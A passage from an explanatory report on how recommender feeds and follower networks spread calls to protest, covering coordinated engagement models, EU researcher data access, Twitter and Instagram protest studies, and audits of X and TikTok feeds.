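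Their model explains when such a campaign can work. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each post. Each cell holds a rating for how much that user engages with that post. The recommender cannot learn every cell, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table and shows each user the post with the highest rating in this simplified version. The simplification can lose the preferences of a small group with unusual tastes, so its members get popular posts that don't interest them while the majority still gets what it likes.

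An invented example shows the arithmetic. Nine tenants care only about a rent rally, and each gives it a rating of 1. The strength of their pattern, which mathematicians call a singular value, is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings:

√(9 × 1²) = 3

If the recommender discards every pattern weaker than 5, it never learns that these nine people want to see the rally. Now 100 other users, who have no personal interest in it, each engage with the post at a rating of 0.5:

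√(9 × 1² + 100 × 0.5²) = √34 ≈ 5.8

The pattern is now strong enough for the recommender to keep, so the nine tenants see the announcement. If only 50 helpers engaged at the same level, the pattern's strength would reach about 4.6 and the campaign would fail. Fifty people could succeed if they engaged more strongly.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign of this kind works if the extra engagement meets two conditions. It must lift the neglected item above the recommender's cutoff, and it must stay below the rating that each majority user gives their own favourite. Otherwise, the system may misclassify the helpers as members of the minority and recommend the wrong things to them. When both conditions hold, the targeted minority gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform also benefits if it values accurate recommendations or total engagement, so a protest against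 its recommender can increase its earnings.

The researchers tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads, using a language model they had trained to recommend young-adult books. In the simulated campaign, 80% of the users with popular tastes added one of ten little-known books to their shelves and interacted with older books by the same authors. Of the 15 test readers who had actually shelved Matthew Crow's book, the model recommended it to one before the campaign and to all 15 afterwards. The model's overall accuracy barely changed.

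Few political campaigns could recruit 80% of the mainstream audience, though Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller shares to work as well. The test also measured whether a book reached readers who already wanted it, whereas march organizers usually need to reach people who have not yet decided that they care. A real platform may also discount engagement that looks coordinated. The result makes it plausible that deliberate boosting could work, but it does not show how many likes a post about a march would need on Instagram.

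Collective engagement makes it even harder to divide up the credit. If coordinated likes from the federation's supporters raised a from 0.4 to 0.5, the post's total views would rise from 33,333 to 50,000. The likes would have caused the additional 16,667 views, but the platform's records would list those views under recommendations and reshares, which delivered them.

### The data that would settle it

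Researchers cannot separate follower reach from recommendation using public counts of views, likes and followers, because an increase in any one of these can raise the others. The same problem affects a regression in a study of TikTok's 2020 Tulsa campaign. To separate the two, researchers need two kinds of data that platforms normally do not share.

One is a record of where each view came from, such as a followed account, a reshare, a recommendation or a search, which would show how many views came through each route. If the record also showed how each person who reshared the post had found it, researchers could trace the chains of reshares and fill in the table for the federation's march.

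The other is a randomised holdout, an experiment in which the platform withholds recommendations from a random group and compares the results. If X stopped recommending the march to a random 1% of users, those users would still see reshares from friends who had found it through recommendations. In the model, their views would fall by about 50%, the share the recommender delivered directly. To measure the full 71% loss, X would have to stop recommending some posts to everyone, or withhold recommendations from whole clusters of users who mostly follow one another. For political posts, either approach would quietly reduce the audience of real marches, and organisers would have good reason to resent that.

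Outside researchers have lost some of the access they once had. Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle the following year, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The European Union has moved the other way. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) distinguish two kinds of access:

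| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Already public on the platform | Not public |
| Who may ask | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Vetted researchers affiliated with a research institution |
| Where they apply | To the platform | To a national regulator |

Both require researchers to be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include harm to civic discourse, elections and public security, so a study of how platforms spread calls to protest could qualify. Vetted researchers must also publish their results free of charge. The tenants' group could not use Article 40(4) to find out what happened to its own post, but a university team could apply to study many such posts.

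Views by source and the results of holdouts would normally fall under Article 40(4). In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, his notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, Bruns (2026) reports that researchers have specifically asked for data from platforms' own experiments. The law gives access to data, so researchers could request the results of a holdout Meta had already run but probably could not make Meta run a new one. They must also apply separately for each platform, which makes it harder to follow a call from TikTok to Instagram.

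The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator has 80 working days, which it can extend, to send the platform a formal request or explain why it cannot. The platform can ask for changes, for example if the data does not exist. Commercial concerns can lead to tighter conditions on access, but they are not automatic grounds for refusal.

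Researchers have been able to apply for data access since October 29, 2025. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported that regulators had not yet approved any.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their rejected request for TikTok data on paid political content, prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included non-public data on reshares outside the platform, which would help show how far posts travel through private messages. The application failed on five of seven criteria. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that researchers should treat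 an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and data-protection staff from the start.

Access to X's data may improve sooner. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X received the first fine under the Act, and that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out.

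Geography is another obstacle, because applicants can be based outside the EU but must study risks within it. A team investigating a rally in Tulsa, Delhi or London would have to show why its research mattered to the EU, and might get data only on the European part of the audience.

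## How protest calls spread through follower networks

Some older Twitter studies come close to showing how a call to march would spread without recommendations, which no outside researcher has been able to test by withholding them from a real march. Until 2016, Twitter's main feed showed posts and retweets from followed accounts, newest first. Several teams recorded how protest messages spread under that system, mostly between 2011 and 2013. In the two-route model, *a*, the number of further views each view gains through recommendation, was close to zero during those years. It was slightly above zero because Twitter's list of trending topics could show a protest hashtag to people who followed nobody involved.

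These studies describe an older version of Twitter. Most US users of the platform, now called X, see the For You feed instead. Researchers would also struggle to repeat the work. The team that studied Spain in 2011 downloaded the follow lists of nearly 90,000 users through Twitter's research interface, which is no longer free. Twitter limited the hourly requests from each internet address, so the team used 128 addresses.

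### How many others have to join first

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a protest or riot before that person will. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins next, and eventually all 100 take part. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would act alone. The two crowds feel almost the same about the cause, so turnout can be a poor guide to support for it.

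In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) studied Spain's protests over the political response to the financial crisis. The protests brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets of 59 cities on May 15, 2011. The data covered 581,750 messages and 87,569 users over 30 days, and a user counted as having joined when they first tweeted with one of 70 protest hashtags. Because people on a social network mainly see what the accounts they follow are doing, the researchers measured each user's threshold as the share of those accounts that had joined before the user did. If Amira followed 40 of the users in the data and ten had joined before she did, her threshold was 0.25.

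The thresholds were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with small peaks at 0 and 0.5. There was no typical number of exposures that people needed before joining. Even with the same threshold of 0.5, someone who follows ten participants would need five exposures, while someone who follows 200 would need 100.

The even spread of thresholds is not strong evidence of influence, because it would also have appeared if everyone had started tweeting in random order, without affecting anyone else. Amira would then have been equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between among the people she followed. The researchers also built their sample from people who tweeted about the protests, and 98% of the users in it had joined by the end. The data therefore contain very little information about people who saw the calls and ignored them.

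Users with thresholds below 0.2 did not respond to bursts, or sudden rises in the number of participants they followed. Everyone else was more likely to join after one. A rise from four to eight in a day would be a larger burst than a rise from 40 to 44. If bursts do persuade people, a tenants' group would do better to have fifty members repost its announcement at the same time than to spread the reposts over a week.

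A burst can also have an outside cause. Police tried to clear the protest camps on May 17, and the authorities declared the protests illegal the next day. Many people who followed one another may have been reacting to the same news. Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues could not control for news exposure, or for the tendency of like-minded people to follow each other. They had a partial check because the news media had not covered the movement before May 15. If coverage had made contacts less important, more people should have joined at low thresholds after that date, but the researchers found no significant shift.

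### Who starts a cascade and who carries it

The first people to join in Spain were scattered across the network, but the largest cascades tended to start near its core. The researchers found the core by removing users with only one connection, then those with two, and so on, recounting the remaining users' connections after each removal. The final group had 1,308 users, each with at least 141 connections inside the group. A user with many followers could still be outside the core if those followers had few connections of their own.

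Most cascades died out quickly, though one reached about 35,000 users. The researchers had no retweet records, so they inferred the cascades by putting two messages in one chain if a user tweeted about the protests and a follower did the same soon afterwards. This method could link two friends who had watched the same television report, even if neither influenced the other. Such coincidences are probably more common in the core, where users have many active contacts, so the method may exaggerate the core's advantage.

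*The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (Barberá, Wang and colleagues, 2015) used retweet records. Its largest dataset held 30 million messages from Turkey's 2013 Gezi Park protests, which began as a sit-in against plans to build on an Istanbul park. Users who tweeted from around the park were most common in the core of the retweet network. Information flowed mainly from the core to the periphery, the many users who retweeted or were retweeted only a few times.

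The researchers then calculated how much the total audience would shrink without the peripheral users. Removing the five outermost layers cut it by slightly more than half, largely because peripheral users were so numerous. They had about as many followers on average as core users, but the outermost layer held 38% of users and the innermost only 0.13%. Removing the three outermost layers in two smaller networks, around the Occupy and Spanish *Indignados* protests of May 2012, also cut the audience by about half.

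Removing the periphery from the protest networks reduced the audience more than the number of messages, because the core wrote so many of the messages. The opposite happened in tweets about the 2014 Oscars, and the two fell by similar amounts in a year of tweets about the US minimum wage. The protests therefore seem to have had a clearer division of labour than the other topics, with a small core supplying much of the news and a large periphery supplying much of the audience.

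However, that audience is a sum of follower counts, so it measures possible exposure rather than views or reach. Someone who follows four participants is counted four times, and someone who never opened Twitter that week is still counted. Barberá and colleagues defend the double counting by arguing that repeated exposure makes people more likely to join.

The gap between followers and viewers is probably wider on a ranked feed. If X ranks reposts lower, as one reading of its August 2026 code suggests, a casual supporter's repost may reach few of that person's followers. But the repost is also a signal to the recommender that someone liked the announcement, which may help it reach strangers. The 2013 data cannot show whether peripheral users matter more or less now.

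Both of these studies count messages, whereas Steinert-Threlkeld (2017), in *Spontaneous Collective Action*, looked at protests on the ground. He compared daily protests in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa with location-tagged communication over 14 months of 2010 and 2011, the period of the Arab Spring. Activity by people with few connections accounted for changes in the level of protest. Activity by the well-connected core did not, and some evidence linked its efforts to fewer protests.

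This does not contradict the Spanish result, because a user can spread a message widely without drawing many people to a protest. A famous activist may have followers all over the world, while a shopkeeper's followers are more likely to live nearby.

*Online social networks and offline protest* (Steinert-Threlkeld, Mocanu and colleagues, 2015) examined the same 16 countries earlier, using almost 14 million tweets. When more tweets converged on particular hashtags, more protests followed the next day, and the media and elites did not appear to be driving the pattern. This does not show that the tweets caused the protests, because people who have already agreed to march may well tweet about it the day before.

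### Whether online networks bring people out

To find out whether a social network causes protests, researchers need some people or places to use it more than others for reasons unrelated to politics. Comparing cities with many and few users is not enough, because a young, well-educated city might have both more users and more protesters. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) found a source of unrelated differences in the early history of VK, Russia's dominant social network.

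One study found that wider use of VK led to more protest activity during the wave of protests in 2011. It compared the home cities of students who attended university alongside VK's founder with those of students who attended the same university several years earlier or later. The founder's fellow students were well placed to join early and bring in people from home. A city that regularly sent students to that university might be unusual in many ways, but whether those students overlapped with the founder was largely chance.

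VK seems to have helped people coordinate rather than turned them against the government, since wider use of VK increased support for the government. Cities whose users were more evenly split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, which makes sense if people needed to see one another's plans in one place. Enikolopov and colleagues also found a threshold in VK's effect, which fits the idea that a network does little for coordination until enough people in a city use it.

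Of the studies from this period, this one provides the strongest evidence that a social network can bring people out to protest. Its conclusion still assumes that overlapping with the founder affected protest only through VK. The study also measures the effect of the whole network, including posts, groups and private messages, so it cannot show how many people any single call to action brought out.

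Coordination may work differently under censorship. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) used 13.2 billion microblog posts from 2009 to 2017 to measure communication between Chinese cities. They found that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes from city to city, despite strict censorship. According to the working-paper version, the effect was short-lived and probably came more from emotional reactions and tacit coordination, with people taking their cue from events elsewhere, than from explicit planning. Protest can therefore spread through a network even when few people see an announcement with a time and place.

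The best evidence on individuals comes from Paris, where more than a million people gathered at the Place de la République in January 2015 after gunmen killed 12 people at the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. In *Social Networks and Protest Participation*, Larson, Nagler and colleagues (2019) compared 764 Twitter users whose location tags placed them at the protest with 764 who were elsewhere in Paris. Everyone in both groups had used a popular hashtag about the attack, so those who were elsewhere had also noticed the event.

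The protesters had far more ties to one another than the comparison group did. *You're More Likely to Protest if Your Friends Are Protesting, Too* (2020), a summary from CSMaP, the New York University centre where two of the researchers work, reports that about 60% of the protesters had at least one tie to another protester in the sample, while fewer than 20% of the comparison group had a tie to anyone else in their group. The protesters also had more mutual follows and more triangles, in which two of a person's contacts are connected to each other.

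This fits long-standing research on offline movements. *The missing link in the diffusion of protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) describes wide agreement that knowing people who are already involved draws newcomers in. But the Paris data do not fully support the summary's title. Friends often share politics, neighbourhoods and jobs, so they may turn up at the same march without persuading each other. Although the study shows that protesters were connected, it cannot show how many would have stayed at home if their friends had.

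### Instagram and the 2023 riots in France

*The age of content*, a preliminary draft by Casanueva-Artís, Méon and Stephan (2025), traces how protests and riots spread through France after a police officer shot and killed 17-year-old Nahel Merzouk on June 27, 2023. It uses evidence from a platform with a recommender feed and records 537 events in 305 municipalities.

To map Instagram ties that the unrest could not have shaped, the researchers started with posts by 49 players in the French men's football team from the two months before the shooting. They collected the people who had commented, then the people who had commented on those people's posts, and so on for three rounds. After leaving out the players, they counted how often people in each town had commented on posts from every other town. They then removed the part explained by distance and each town's overall activity. The remaining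 ties showed which towns had unusually strong links on Instagram.

Towns with strong links to places where unrest had just broken out were more likely to have unrest the next day. One comment beyond the expected number linking a town to such a place raised the expected number of events by about 6%, from a very low baseline of 0.0022 events per town per day. The researchers found no significant effect on the same day or after two or three days.

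Because the comments came before the shooting, this is better evidence than a rise in hashtags just before a protest. But distant towns with many Instagram ties may also share family ties or private group chats. People can also comment only on posts they have seen, some of which Instagram recommended to them. The estimate therefore combines the effects of following, sharing and recommendation, and cannot show what would have happened with a chronological feed.

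The study also used a language model to classify 1,150 of the most-liked posts about Nahel Merzouk. Among posts that supported the movement, 48% contained a call to action, and about 10% gave specific instructions, such as a time or place. Exposure to posts with specific instructions had the strongest link to unrest. Exposure to general calls had a weaker link, and exposure to supportive posts without a call was associated with less unrest.

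Comments followed a different pattern, with supportive posts that made no call drawing at least as many as those that did. The researchers found no clear effect of specific instructions on comments. Posts showing clashes with the police drew more comments but were associated with less unrest, perhaps because they frightened people.

Casanueva-Artís and colleagues did not assign these posts at random, and people may be more likely to publish a time and place where a gathering is already likely. But if the pattern holds for peaceful rallies, an organiser who judges posts by their comments could choose the wrong ones. A recommender that heavily weights predicted replies could also promote the wrong posts, on a much larger scale, by ranking a post that people argue about above one that tells them where to go.

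### Why views need not become attendance

*Social Media's Role in Political and Societal Mobilization* (Haßler, Magin and Russmann, 2023) quotes earlier research on why people stay out of politics: "because they can't, because they don't want to, or because nobody asked". Seeing the rent rally announcement removes only the last reason. It doesn't help a tenant who works on Saturdays, and one short post may do little to persuade a tenant who doubts that rallies work.

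It can also matter who passes the announcement on, because people may have a threshold, attending only if enough of their friends are going. Suppose the threshold is three friends and the announcement gets 6,000 views. If a recommender shows it once each to 6,000 people who know nobody involved, none of them would attend. But if the views come from 1,500 local tenants who each see it four times, from four different friends who say they are going, all 1,500 could attend. Predicting turnout from reach would be misleading here, since reach is four times as high in the first case.

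The example assumes that people respond to whether their friends take part. In Granovetter's original model, they respond to the total number taking part. A stranger who sees thousands of likes on the announcement might then expect a big crowd and decide to go, so recommended views would do much more to increase turnout. The Paris and Spanish studies fit the friend-based version better, but neither rules out that friends made similar choices because they were similar people.

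Researchers could test this by linking records of who saw a call, and from whom, to records of who attended. None of these studies had both. The Spanish study treated a tweet as joining the protest, and the Russian and French studies had protest records but no individual viewing histories. The Paris study could confirm attendance only for the few marchers who shared their location. Organisers often have registration lists, which are a better guide to attendance than view counts, but the 2020 Tulsa rally showed that registrations can far exceed attendance.

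## Audits comparing ranked and chronological feeds

Unlike the protest studies, feed audits record what individual people saw in their feeds. Researchers compare the posts a recommender feed shows a user with those a chronological feed shows the same user, or a similar one. They have obtained the two feeds in several ways. Twitter kept a random group of its users on the chronological feed. One academic team copied both feeds of the same people at the same time, and another ran artificial accounts that switched between feeds throughout the day.

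### The amplification ratio

Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, introduced the measure that many later audits have adapted. They took the proportion of people on the recommender feed who saw at least one post from a given set, and divided it by the same proportion for people on the chronological feed. They then expressed the result as a percentage difference:

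A = (p_recommender / p_chronological − 1) × 100%

Suppose 4,000 renters use the recommender feed and 1,000 use the chronological one. The rent rally announcement reaches 240 renters on the recommender feed (6%) and 40 on the chronological feed (4%). The amplification ratio is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, or +50%. At 0%, people on both feeds are equally likely to see the announcement, and at −50%, people on the recommender feed are half as likely to see it as people on the chronological feed.

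Other audits compare the share of each feed that a kind of post takes up, which can rise even when the number of those posts falls. If Amira scrolls through 100 posts in her chronological feed and ten are political, the share is 10%. If she then scrolls through 50 posts in For You and six are political, the share is 12%. The political share is 20% higher in For You, although she saw four fewer political posts there.

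### Twitter's own holdout

When Twitter began ranking its main feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological feed. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts, and Twitter maintained it for years. It is close to the randomised holdout that would help separate the effect of recommendation from that of follower reach. Huszár and colleagues, some of whom worked at Twitter, compared the group with a larger sample of users on the recommender feed, tracking posts by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020.

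All the major parties studied reached more people on the recommender feed than on the chronological one. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the United Kingdom, where the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, and the recommender did not consistently favour either governing or opposition parties.

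But for individual politicians, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification. Some politicians gained as much as 400%, while others lost reach. This can be consistent with the party-level result because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed, and the recommender doubles each one's reach. If they both reach the same 200 people, their party's amplification is 100%. If each reaches a different 200, the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 300%. A tenants' federation with twenty branches could likewise gain proportionally more reach from a recommender than any one branch does.

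The experiment could not show why the right gained more. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes a follow-up in which Brown and colleagues collected Twitter data and suggested that more people were interacting with posts from the mainstream right. The headline of their Washington Post article raised the possibility that users were mocking conservative politicians. A recommender that rewards replies could spread a post whether the replies are supportive or mocking.

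The recommender also indirectly affected the holdout group, because people on the chronological feed still saw retweets by users who had found posts through it. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the two groups look more alike, so the true effects were probably larger than the measured ones. The figures are from Twitter in 2020, before Elon Musk bought it and X replaced the ranking system, so they don't show how X treats any party today.

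### Paired feeds in February 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared ranked and chronological feeds for the same people. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that copied the top posts from their recommender feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about the first ten posts from each feed, mixed together in random order.

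The recommender's posts expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. Its posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants said they were less keen to see the political posts it chose than those in the chronological feed.

A tenants' group's post reading "Rent rally, Saturday, 2 p.m., Market Square" expresses no anger. The group might get more views by opening with an attack on a local landlord, but Milli and colleagues did not test whether such a change would bring people to the rally. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than a comparison sample of Twitter users, and the study examined only the first ten posts in a feed, which are part of what people read in a session.

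### Who gained visibility, and why

Alexandros Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed these data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, whose final version appeared in May 2026. They counted how many participants had each account in each feed. Because most participants leaned left, they matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar left-leaning participants. The table gives their counts and the resulting amplification ratios for the US president's account and some of the accounts that changed most.

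| Account | Participants with the account in their chronological feed | Participants with it in their recommender feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 | 179 | +90% |
| Hodgetwins, conservative comedians | 11 | 50 | +355% |
| Jack Posobiec, right-wing activist | 31 | 63 | +103% |
| President of the United States | 74 | 68 | −8% |
| The New York Times | 56 | 23 | −59% |
| Associated Press | 52 | 12 | −77% |
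| The Onion, satirical site | 46 | 3 | −93% |

Right-leaning accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and left-leaning accounts lost it. But many of the accounts that gained most were also provocateurs, and many of those that lost most were news organisations. To separate politics from behaviour, Efstratiou and colleagues estimated how each characteristic was related to a change in visibility, holding the others constant, for 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed.

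Musk's attention had the strongest positive association with an account's visibility. If he had replied to or retweeted an account since buying Twitter, the recommender showed it to an average of 1.5 more of the 376 participants, or about four more people per thousand. Accounts also gained visibility if more of their posts stirred up controversy or conflict. Verified businesses and government bodies lost visibility. Paying for Twitter Blue made no detectable difference, even though the code Twitter published a month later multiplied subscribers' scores.

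Once the calculation included these characteristics, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over politically neutral ones. On average, 30% of right-leaning accounts' posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning and 28 left-leaning accounts, whereas the expected numbers were 48 and 55 respectively if political leaning had made no difference. Efstratiou and colleagues therefore conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and whom they attracted, rather than because of their politics as such.

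This is good evidence against the idea that Twitter must have programmed its recommender to look for right-wing accounts. It is weaker evidence that politics made no difference. If Musk replied to people because he shared their views, his attention was one of the ways their politics helped them, and adjusting for it hides that help. Left-leaning accounts also still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after all the adjustments. These are correlations, so Musk may have been replying to accounts that were already growing.

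Two smaller results are discouraging for organisers. Other things being equal, accounts lost visibility if they posted more political content or often linked to outside websites. A tenants' group that posts almost entirely about rent policy and always includes a registration link does both.

### An audit with AI-driven accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform shows them. This avoids the expense of recruiting hundreds of people and lets researchers control how the accounts behave. Older sock puppets mostly followed simple scripts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead used the language model GPT-4o to choose how each account would react to each post.

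One audit used 1,120 accounts on X from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. The researchers wrote 14 personas with characteristics such as age, home city and political outlook, and gave each persona 80 accounts. GPT-4o first picked accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions. Each account then had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, four on the For You feed and four on the chronological feed. For every post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The audit recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

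Because every account used both feeds, Morosini and colleagues could compare the share of each kind of post in the two:

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
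| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

*Not statistically different from zero.

A 14.2% rise takes political content from 38% of the feed to about 43%, or roughly five more posts per hundred. Toxic posts rose by a much larger percentage, but from such a low base that the increase was fewer than two posts per hundred.

The recommender increased political content more for left-leaning accounts than for right-leaning ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pattern for partisan posts is clearer. For You showed both groups more right-leaning posts but did not show left-leaning accounts a larger share of left-leaning posts, so it was not simply giving each side more of what it liked. Gauthier and colleagues also found that X's recommender promoted conservative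 content in their 2023 experiment.

The last row shows that among left-leaning accounts, For You gave less space to authors with more followers than the median, which leaves more room for a group with 3,000 followers. Among right-leaning accounts, it gave those authors considerably more space. A small conservative group calling a rally could therefore have had a harder time reaching its natural audience through For You than a small left-wing group, even though right-leaning posts did better overall.

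Artificial accounts are a poor substitute for people in some respects. These were new, had no friends or history, and were instructed to react to at least one post in five. GPT-4o's idea of how a conservative pensioner would behave also trained the feed that the researchers were measuring. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the amounts of amplification. The chronological feed was also a flawed baseline, because its posts came from accounts that X had suggested. The platform therefore influenced the baseline from the first day, which is the problem Lum and Lazovich described.

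Efstratiou and colleagues found that political accounts lost visibility in February 2023, while Morosini and colleagues found that political posts gained it in November 2024. The results may differ because the recommender had changed or because an election had just taken place in November 2024. The methods may also explain the difference, since Efstratiou and colleagues compared accounts that were equally agitating, whereas Morosini and colleagues counted all political posts together, including the angry ones that recommenders tend to favour.

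### TikTok, where follows matter less

Most viewing on TikTok takes place in the For You feed, so auditors can learn little from a feed of followed accounts about what people would otherwise watch. They have instead compared artificial accounts with opposite political interests. These comparisons can show whether TikTok treats the two sides differently, but not whether it shows more politics than a chronological feed would.

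For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up new accounts every week from the end of April 2024 to the day before the election. Each partisan account spent its first day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching videos recommended on TikTok's For You page. The researchers completed 323 of these runs, in New York, Texas and Georgia, and collected more than 280,000 recommendations.

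Ibrahim and colleagues found that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did, and it was mostly attacks on Democrats. The real gap was larger than predicted by models that recommended videos based on public engagement counts such as likes, comments and plays.

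That makes popularity unlikely to explain all of it, but TikTok also uses signals that outsiders cannot see, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Their training videos may have contributed, because eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, whose viewers may have different habits. The researchers could also classify only videos with English transcripts, about 23% of the distinct videos they collected, so the results would have missed a silent clip with "Saturday, 2 p.m." written across it.

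A later audit had the opposite result. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026 on topics from cooking to the flat earth. A language model chose which videos each account would watch, like and bookmark. On US politics, TikTok's recommendations drifted towards left-leaning videos. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may have caused this.

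Only 20 of those accounts were interested in US politics, and they interacted with videos differently from the 2024 accounts, so the two audits do not prove that TikTok's political skew reversed. Even so, their results make it unwise to cite the 2024 skew as a permanent feature of the app. Pecher and colleagues also found that TikTok strengthened an interest in US politics but tended to steer accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral videos. TikTok might therefore treat videos about a climate march and an anti-government rally quite differently, even if both counted as political in another audit.

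### Posts from accounts the user does not follow

X's For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so comparing it with the chronological feed mixes the effects of ranking and of a larger pool of posts. These two effects can work in opposite directions.

Suppose 900 of the tenants' group's followers would see the rally announcement on the chronological feed. On For You, 600 followers and 900 strangers see it. The amplification ratio is 1,500/900, or +67%, but the recommender has cut the announcement's reach among followers by a third. The group may be pleased with the total, or it may find that the 300 followers who missed the announcement were the people most likely to come. For a single stranger, the ratio is undefined because the chronological figure is zero.

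Some researchers avoid this problem by excluding posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared what participants saw with everything their followed accounts had published. If the accounts Amira follows published 500 posts and she saw 50, her baseline is one in ten. If one of those accounts, a tenants' group, published 20 posts, she would be expected to see two. If she saw four, the group's amplification was 100%. This method needs no chronological feed, but it doesn't measure the group's reach among people who have never heard of it.

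In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used the same restriction to study 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. They recorded which posts by followed accounts appeared in For You and which values those posts expressed. People generally followed accounts that shared their values, but the recommender tended to promote the posts that matched those values less well, particularly for Democrats. It favored posts about tradition, security and obeying rules over posts about caring for others. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible, because people, especially Democrats, often reply to posts they disagree with, but they have not yet tested that explanation in an experiment.

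If the pattern applies to calls to action, an appeal to look after neighbours could be at a disadvantage even among followers who agree with it. The landlord's supporters might see the announcement because they often argue with tenants.

### No audit of calls to action

Morosini and colleagues counted a post as political if it clearly referred to the election, public policy, government institutions, politicians or party positions, a category far broader than calls to action. If 1,000 political posts in the chronological feed included 25 calls to action, an increase of 14.2% would mean 1,142 political posts in a For You feed of the same length. Those might include 60 calls to action or none without changing the 14.2% headline figure.

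No published audit appears to have compared how visible calls to action are in recommender and chronological feeds. The closest is probably *#TulsaFlop* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020), a case study of how TikTok's recommender influenced collective action around a single rally.

Researchers could start by labeling the calls to action in the data that Milli and colleagues have made available, using a language model as Efstratiou and colleagues did to label the posts as political or agitating. There might be too few calls, however. If one post in 500 was a call, the 171,000 different posts in the data would include about 340, most of which only one participant would have seen. A better audit would recruit people in a particular city before a known series of rallies. It would also have to record when each person saw each call, because the amplification ratio counts a view after a rally the same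 as a view before it.

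## Experiments that changed people's feeds

An audit can show that a recommender feed contains more posts from activists, but not what people do after seeing those posts for weeks. To learn that, researchers need to assign people to feeds at random. Gauthier and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. X let users switch between For You and a chronological tab, so the researchers paid people to stay on the one they were assigned.

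The survey company YouGov recruited US users who were on X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Each person was randomly assigned to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for using their assigned feed and returning for a second survey, and 85% said they had used that feed always or most of the time.

Participants were already using one of the two feeds, so the draw created two experiments. It moved 580 of the 1,206 chronological-feed users to For You, and 1,841 of the 3,759 For You users to the chronological feed. The rest kept their usual feed and served as comparison groups.

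### What people saw

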